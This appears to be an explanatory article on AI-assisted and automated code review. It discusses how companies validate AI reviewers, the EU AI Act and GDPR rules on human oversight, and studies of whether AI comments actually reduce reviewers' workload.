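The company extended automated approval to project plans after it gained confidence in Claude's risk assessments. Teams can now approve the security review of their own project if Claude rates the launch's risk as low enough.

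A new AI reviewer at Anthropic starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, in which it suggests comments and a person decides whether to post them. The company lifts this restriction once it trusts the reviewer.

A trial of this kind can quickly expose a bad AI reviewer, but it can't prove that a reviewer is extremely safe. The most important changes to check are those the AI would have accepted on its own. If it would accept 60% of changes, the team needs to review 500 to collect 300 acceptances. If people find no faults in those 300, the team can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of the changes the AI accepts are faulty, though the limit is somewhat higher if people miss some faults. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 are faulty would take 50,000 changes. The team also saves no review time during the trial.

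Agreement between the AI and people can also mislead, because a person who sees the AI's verdict first may go along with it out of automation bias. On at least some of the changes, the person should decide before seeing the verdict.

### What the law reserves for people

European law limits how far companies can take people out of some decisions, although it rarely requires a person to read every output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, a provider must design such a system so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

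- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to be proportionate to the risks and to the system's autonomy. A company could arguably comply by monitoring a system and inspecting samples of its outputs, at least where the stakes for each person are low. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities may be exempt if EU or national law treats this two-person check as disproportionate.

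These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

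It is also unclear how regulators will judge whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained on automation bias, but it takes an experiment, for example with planted errors, to show whether staff catch mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the duty on providers, when the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. For example, a provider can warn a hospital about automation bias but can't control how much time its doctors have for each message.

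Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Even then, the company must protect the person's rights, which may include letting them ask for a human to step in.

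A code change to the web shop's address form isn't a decision about a person, but Article 22 would probably apply if the shop let an agent refuse O'Brien credit. Having someone approve the agent's refusals without reading them wouldn't change that. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person takes a meaningful and active part in it. By that standard, someone who approves hundreds of decisions an hour may not count as a human reviewer.

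Inspecting a sample wouldn't help O'Brien either, unless the sample included his application before the shop refused it. Sampling measures how well the company's system works overall, but Article 22 protects each person separately. A company that relies on sampling for such decisions therefore needs one of the three exceptions and enough staff to handle requests for human intervention.

Article 22 may change. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, the European Commission proposed weakening it in November 2025, but an early draft of the member states' position dropped that change. The member states agreed on their position on the wider package in October 2026, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament settles its own (White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

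### Whether people should read every change

No such law covers most software, so companies can decide whether a person reads every change. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, a reply to Houck, Laycock (2026) argues against having a person read every change. She is the chief technology officer of Thoughtworks, a software consultancy.

Laycock accepts that review spreads knowledge, trains junior engineers and keeps a design consistent, but objects that it does so too late, after someone has written the code. She argues that colleagues who want to compare solutions should do so before choosing one, and that a junior engineer learns more from working beside an experienced one than from reading finished code. She would move those conversations into pair programming and design sessions, and leave formatting and known security problems to automated checks.

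People would then review only the exceptions. Laycock's examples include fundamental changes to the architecture, changes that cross a sensitive security boundary or could cause very widespread damage, and unfamiliar parts of a critical system. She also includes anything the team doesn't feel confident about. An automated risk score can't easily capture that lack of confidence, because it may come from a developer's vague memory of an old outage.

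Houck worries that teams will automate review because they see it as a way of finding defects, and lose its other benefits without noticing. He thinks much of the overload comes from bad habits that predate AI. In a 2016 Microsoft survey of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted for review. He recommends small, well-explained changes and protected time for reviewers. He doesn't ask people to read everything, though, and he praises RADAR for saving human attention for the changes that need it. His earlier research found that developers ideally want to spend only about 7% of their time on review.

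They therefore agree that people should concentrate on risky changes, and disagree mainly about how a team maintains its understanding of the rest. Laycock is right that a conversation before the work can influence the design, and one design session can cover dozens of changes by agents. But a busy team can skip that conversation, whereas it has to do a required review. A team that drops required reviews and doesn't hold the design sessions will understand less of its own software each month. Neither offers data on which approach leaves engineers knowing more. A company could find out by asking engineers to explain or repair parts of the system that agents had recently changed, and comparing the results from teams using each approach.

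Adams and colleagues see a similar tradeoff at Meta. They consider it favourable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those that people typically review. Few engineers learn much from reviewing the deletion of unused code, for example. Adams and colleagues warn that the tradeoff may become less favourable as RADAR takes on more.

### Companies that cut human review and companies that added it

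Like Anthropic and Meta, Intercom no longer requires a person to approve every change. Clinton reports that the company, which makes customer service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. If both figures cover the same period, downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds.

The fall in downtime is encouraging, but automatic approval probably didn't cause most of it. Intercom automatically approved only 19% of its pull requests, and it presumably chose low-risk ones that wouldn't have caused much downtime anyway. Better tests or smaller changes could explain the fall. Automatic approval may also have helped indirectly by giving reviewers more time for the other pull requests.

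Amazon reportedly went in the other direction. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The policy followed several serious outages of Amazon's shopping website in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout, account access and prices for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors, and acknowledged that safeguards weren't yet fully established.

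Amazon disputes this. It told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It blamed the AI-related incident on an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information. If that is right, a senior engineer who checked only AI-written code would not have caught the cause of any of the incidents. Requiring approval for any change that could take down the checkout, whether a person or an AI wrote it, would have been more likely to work.

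Requiring senior approval for every AI-assisted change would also take more time than senior engineers may have. If a senior engineer approves the work of eight colleagues who each submit three such changes a day, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take six hours a day, and the engineer would soon start rushing them or fall behind.

In June, Amazon's top security engineer warned that human approval breaks down under repetition because people are "not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). This is a reason to require senior approval only rarely. If only one in ten of the AI-assisted changes could cause a serious outage, the senior engineer would have two or three a day to approve and could spend an hour on each.

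## Whether automated review lightens the human workload

An AI reviewer that finds real faults can still leave people with as much work as before, because they have to read its comments as well as the code. Suppose a person takes 12 minutes to read each of 100 outputs, or 1,200 minutes in total, and that automated comments add 3 minutes to each output a person still reads.

| Outputs people skip | Outputs people read | Total minutes | Change |
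|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,500 | +25% |
| 20 | 80 | 1,200 | None |
| 40 | 60 | 900 | −25% |
| 60 | 40 | 600 | −50% |

The team saves time only if people can skip more than 20 outputs. In general, the share they skip has to exceed a/(t + a), where t is the reading time per output and a is the time the comments add. If shorter comments added only 1 minute, the team would break even by skipping 8% of outputs.

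Automated comments can also save time by preventing second reviews. In the earlier example of 6 new changes a day, halving the share that reviewers send back would cut the number of reviews from 8 to 6.9. But at 15 minutes each, those 6.9 reviews would take 103 minutes, which is longer than 8 reviews at 12 minutes each (96 minutes). The comments would also have to save some reading time, for example by explaining what a long change does.

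### What reviewers at one large company reported

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied a large multinational company that encourages its developers to experiment with AI. Newman did the work as an intern at Microsoft, where the other three authors work, but the paper doesn't name the company it studied. The team interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026.

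Among respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. None of four measures of AI review was associated with an easier workload: whether people used AI to review, how often they used it, whether they saw AI comments on the changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

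Yet 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster, and 11% said it had made it slower. Both results can be true if developers with more to review are more likely to use AI. Suppose one developer reviews 50 changes a week without AI, which takes 10 hours at 12 minutes each. Another has 80 changes, which would take 16 hours, but AI cuts this to 12. The second developer has more trouble keeping up even though AI saves four hours a week. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

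The correlation therefore can't show whether AI review adds to the workload or reduces it. The comparison group was also small, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and some of the rest may have had little to review. Only 9% of the people invited responded, and the most overloaded may be underrepresented because they ignored the invitation, or overrepresented because they wanted to complain. But the survey does show that access to AI review isn't enough to make keeping up easy. Almost everyone at this company had it, yet respondents who agreed that keeping up was difficult outnumbered those who disagreed by more than three to one.

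The survey also asked which strategies helped, apart from using AI to review. Respondents chose up to two from those they had used or seen:

| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
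| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers review training or sessions for sharing tools | 12% | 10% |

This ranking favours common strategies, because people couldn't choose one they had never encountered. Training ranks low in the table, but about five in six of those who had encountered it put it in their top two, compared with about a third of those who had encountered extra people or hours. These ratios are rough, since someone who had seen only two strategies might simply have picked both. Newman and colleagues also caution that a strategy people find helpful hasn't necessarily improved their reviews.

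### Projects that merged changes faster

The best results from everyday use come from Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's review agent, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft comments. A second model removes comments that don't fit the code, and a third removes those unlikely to lead to a change. In one week of July 2025, developers changed the code in response to 38.7% of the agent's comments, close to the 44.5% for human comments.

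From January to July 2025, pull requests with the agent's comments merged in a median of 14.35 hours, 31% less than the 20.73 hours for pull requests without them in the same repositories. Those with the agent's comments also had 36% fewer human comments, averaging 2.87 instead of 4.45.

Atlassian didn't assign the comments at random, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of changes. As a check, the researchers compared the 52 weeks before the agent's wide release with the 24 weeks after it. Merge times and human comments fell significantly. This makes it less likely that a difference between the groups explains the whole result, but other changes at Atlassian around the same time could also have caused these drops.

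Automated review can speed up merging without reducing the time people spend reading code. If the agent finds a bug in the evening and the author fixes it before a colleague looks at the code in the morning, the change may merge hours earlier, which benefits customers, but the colleague still spends the usual 12 minutes on it.

The fall in human comments is harder to interpret. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues take it as a sign of a lighter workload, whereas *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* treats fewer comments per line as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. The agent doesn't seem to have just made the comments that people would have made. In a test on 1,468 past pull requests, it matched the place and meaning of a human comment in only 7%. Authors may have tidied their code in response to the agent, leaving reviewers with less to say, or reviewers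 may have looked less closely because the agent had already commented. A count of the faults that escaped review would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) likewise reports that an AI assistant, which covers more than 90% of the company's pull requests, helps engineers complete them sooner. The claim is about speed, and it comes from the company that built the assistant.

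Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 207 projects through 1.02 million pull requests, from before they used generative AI reviewers until they used review agents. They measured the days from submission to decision and divided them by the thousands of lines changed:

| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Before AI reviewers | With review agents |
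|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 8.5 days | 6.0 days |
| Rapidly, once agents were available | 10.4 days | 5.9 days |
| Rapidly, with earlier language-model reviewers | 5.4 days | 5.3 days (not a significant change) |

Dividing by length can exaggerate the gain. A 200-line change that takes two days counts as 10 days per 1,000 lines, but a 400-line change that takes two days counts as 5. In the first two groups, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so some of the improvement may come from longer changes rather than quicker decisions.

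The study found no matching gain in quality, but it measured quality by counting "review smells", warning signs such as an empty description or a very large change, which indicate little about faults. The increase in smells came mainly from "review buddies", where one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request triggers this smell automatically, however many faults it finds.

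In the reviews that agents started or that involved several agents, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then added a single short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. That reviewer saved time but approved the fix without seeing the bug it was meant to fix. When a person started the review and a language model joined later, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in reviews without AI.

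An earlier study by the same team, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviews that an agent started had 30.6% fewer rounds than human reviews of human-written code. This may overstate the saving, because nobody followed up the agent's first review in about 86% of these conversations. The code's author may have fixed the problem without replying, or ignored the comment. The study counted rounds and didn't measure how much time people spent in either case.

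### Experiments on reviewers' time and attention

Experiments can separate the effect of AI comments from differences between changes. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted faults. The developers did some reviews without help and some with a review by GPT-4. For others, they received a list of every planted fault, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated. Each condition had 24 reviews:

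| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete list of planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Planted faults in a typical final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers who received a complete and correct list of AI comments spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their own. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that AI comments slow reviewers down, but it gives no sign that even complete and correct ones save time.

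GPT-4's reviews also steered developers' attention. They identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers added few others. Together, the unaided reviews had comments on 484 different lines, while those that started from GPT-4's had comments on only 371, because developers concentrated on the places it had pointed out. A second human reviewer is less useful if both people start from the same AI comments, since they are more likely to miss the same faults. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before looking at the automated review.

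The complete list made developers more productive. The programs had four planted faults on average, and developers spent about 14 minutes per fault found when they had the list, compared with about 21 minutes when they didn't. A much better AI reviewer could therefore help people catch more faults without reducing the time they spend on review. Today's AI reviewers are better than GPT-4 but still miss many faults, and real changes are often harder to understand than these programs, which had at most 528 lines.

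Experiments inside companies give mixed results. In July 2023, Google gave about half of its developers, chosen at random, a tool that comments on coding practices. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), this had no significant effect on how long reviews lasted, how much time developers actively spent on them or how many rounds they took. The tool is old, and comments about coding practices probably don't help with the hardest part of a review.

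Another tool did better in tests by its makers. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports an A/B experiment in which the tool substantially reduced review time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) puts the reduction at 23% per review and 40% per line of code, in an experiment with more than 200 engineers. This is the best experimental evidence that AI comments can speed up review. However, review time can include hours of waiting, so people didn't necessarily spend 23% less time reading.

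*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that reads a human reviewer's comment and writes the code to address it. In a randomised trial, reviewers who saw these fixes took more than 5% longer because they stopped to check them, even though the code's author decided whether to use them. Meta then showed the fixes to authors and collapsed them for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared. An extra 5% on a 12-minute review is 36 seconds, or an hour over 100 reviews.

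These studies measured different outcomes, which explains part of their disagreement:

| Outcome | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until merge | Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | Median 31% shorter |
| Time until decision | Zhong and colleagues | Shorter per 1,000 lines in two of three groups |
| Reviewers' time | Tufano and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Reviewers' time | *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* | No significant difference |
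| Reviewers' time | Maddila and colleagues | More than 5% longer when reviewers saw AI fixes |
| Planted faults found | Tufano and colleagues | No more with GPT-4's review |
| Reviewers' own accounts | Newman and colleagues | Faster reviews, but no less difficulty keeping up |

None of these results measures how many errors get past review. A company could merge changes sooner, spend less time on each one and let more errors through, and most of these measures would still show an improvement.

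### Why people still have so much to review

False alarms take time to dismiss, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the complete list in the laboratory experiment contained none and still didn't save time. At the company that Newman and her colleagues studied, 54% of respondents said that the AI missed some important issues at least half the time, while 35% said that it made inaccurate comments that often. Missed faults may matter more for the workload, because a human reviewer who expects them can't safely skip checking the output.

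Growing volume explains the survey results much better. In the opening example, skipping 40% of outputs saved a quarter of the time. If the number of outputs rises by 35.7%, as the number of pull requests did at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, people who skip the same share have 81 left to read. Reading those takes 1,221 minutes, so the whole saving is gone.

He and colleagues studied a company that had aimed to double its merged pull requests per engineer. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the total number of pull requests doubled, people would still have had about 53% more to review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting more work skip human review, not by reviewing faster. But higher volume can't explain why AI comments failed to save time in the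 laboratory, where everyone had a fixed amount to review.

The evidence that authors have stopped checking their own work is mixed. In the survey, 49% said it was more common than before AI for authors to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it was less common. One interviewee complained that authors submit whatever the agent produced and expect other people to find the problems. Rahman and colleagues call this "reviewability debt", meaning the explaining, testing and ownership that an author leaves to the reviewer.

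But the survey found no significant rise in problems that authors should have caught, and respondents said descriptions lacked important context less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees were more critical because many of them had unusually heavy review loads. The extra rounds of discussion on AI-written code could come from careless authors, but also from code that is harder to understand. Careless authors are therefore probably a serious problem for some reviewers, but not the main cause of overload everywhere.

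The best explanation for the experiments' results is that people reread the code. The developers in the laboratory had to understand the code before they could judge a comment about it, even when the comment was right. Meta's reviewers checked fixes that they could have left to the author. In the survey, 46% worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient after they had relied on AI, which is a good reason to read the code again. As long as people read everything, automated comments only add work (first row of the opening table). The changes that Meta's RADAR accepts are an exception, and Adams and colleagues report 35% less review time for them.

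The two best-supported causes are rereading, which keeps the saving on each output small, and growing volume, which then uses up that saving. Better precision would help, but the total workload won't fall until a team reduces the number of outputs people read or the work each one needs.

### Moving checks back to the author

Respondents gave their highest rating to having authors review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before anyone else sees them. If authors deal with the automated comments in the opening example, reviewers go back to spending 12 minutes per output and authors spend the other 3. The total is still 1,500 minutes, but authors spend the extra 300 instead of reviewers, who are the bottleneck. If self-review also halves the share of changes that reviewers send back, the number of reviews falls by 14%.

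Authors can also judge many of the comments better, since they know what the change is for. A reviewer who runs an AI tool on someone else's work has to verify everything it reports, and one interviewee avoided using AI this way for that reason. Another interviewee, an engineering manager, tells the team to run a review agent before opening a pull request, then runs AI on the pull request to see whether they did.

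It is safer to run this check with a different model from the one that wrote the code. Even then, Newman and colleagues note that authors and reviewers see a change from different perspectives, so the author's check may not free reviewers to concentrate on design. An author who approves the agent's work without reading it may also approve its self-review unread.

Meta has built a tool that gives authors something more specific to check. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, which compares what a developer wanted with what the agent did:

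1. One model works out the developer's intention from the conversation with the agent, the linked task and similar records, without looking at the code change.
2. Another reads the change and describes what it does, without seeing that conversation.
3. A third compares the two and scores the difference, called drift, from 0 to 100.
4. A separate step picks out the few parts of the change that most need a person's attention.

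In the web shop, the intention would be "let customers enter names with apostrophes", and the description of the faulty change would be "removes apostrophes from names". The author could see the mismatch without reading any code. A check like this can catch a mistake that the agent has also built into its tests, if the conversation makes the developer's intention clear.

On 118 changes, ARCTIC's drift scores agreed closely with human ratings. During the rollout, showing the scores to developers reduced drift by an additional 5.76 points, though this comparison wasn't randomised. The paper reports that Meta has attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes since the launch. This does measure escaped errors, but its value depends on how many changes it covers, how risky they were and how carefully anyone traced later defects to them.

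To find out whether checks by authors reduce the total workload, a company could require them in a randomly chosen half of its teams. It would need to record authors' time as well as reviewers' time, because timing only the reviewers would miss the work the checks add for authors. It would also need to trace faults found in production back to the changes that caused them.
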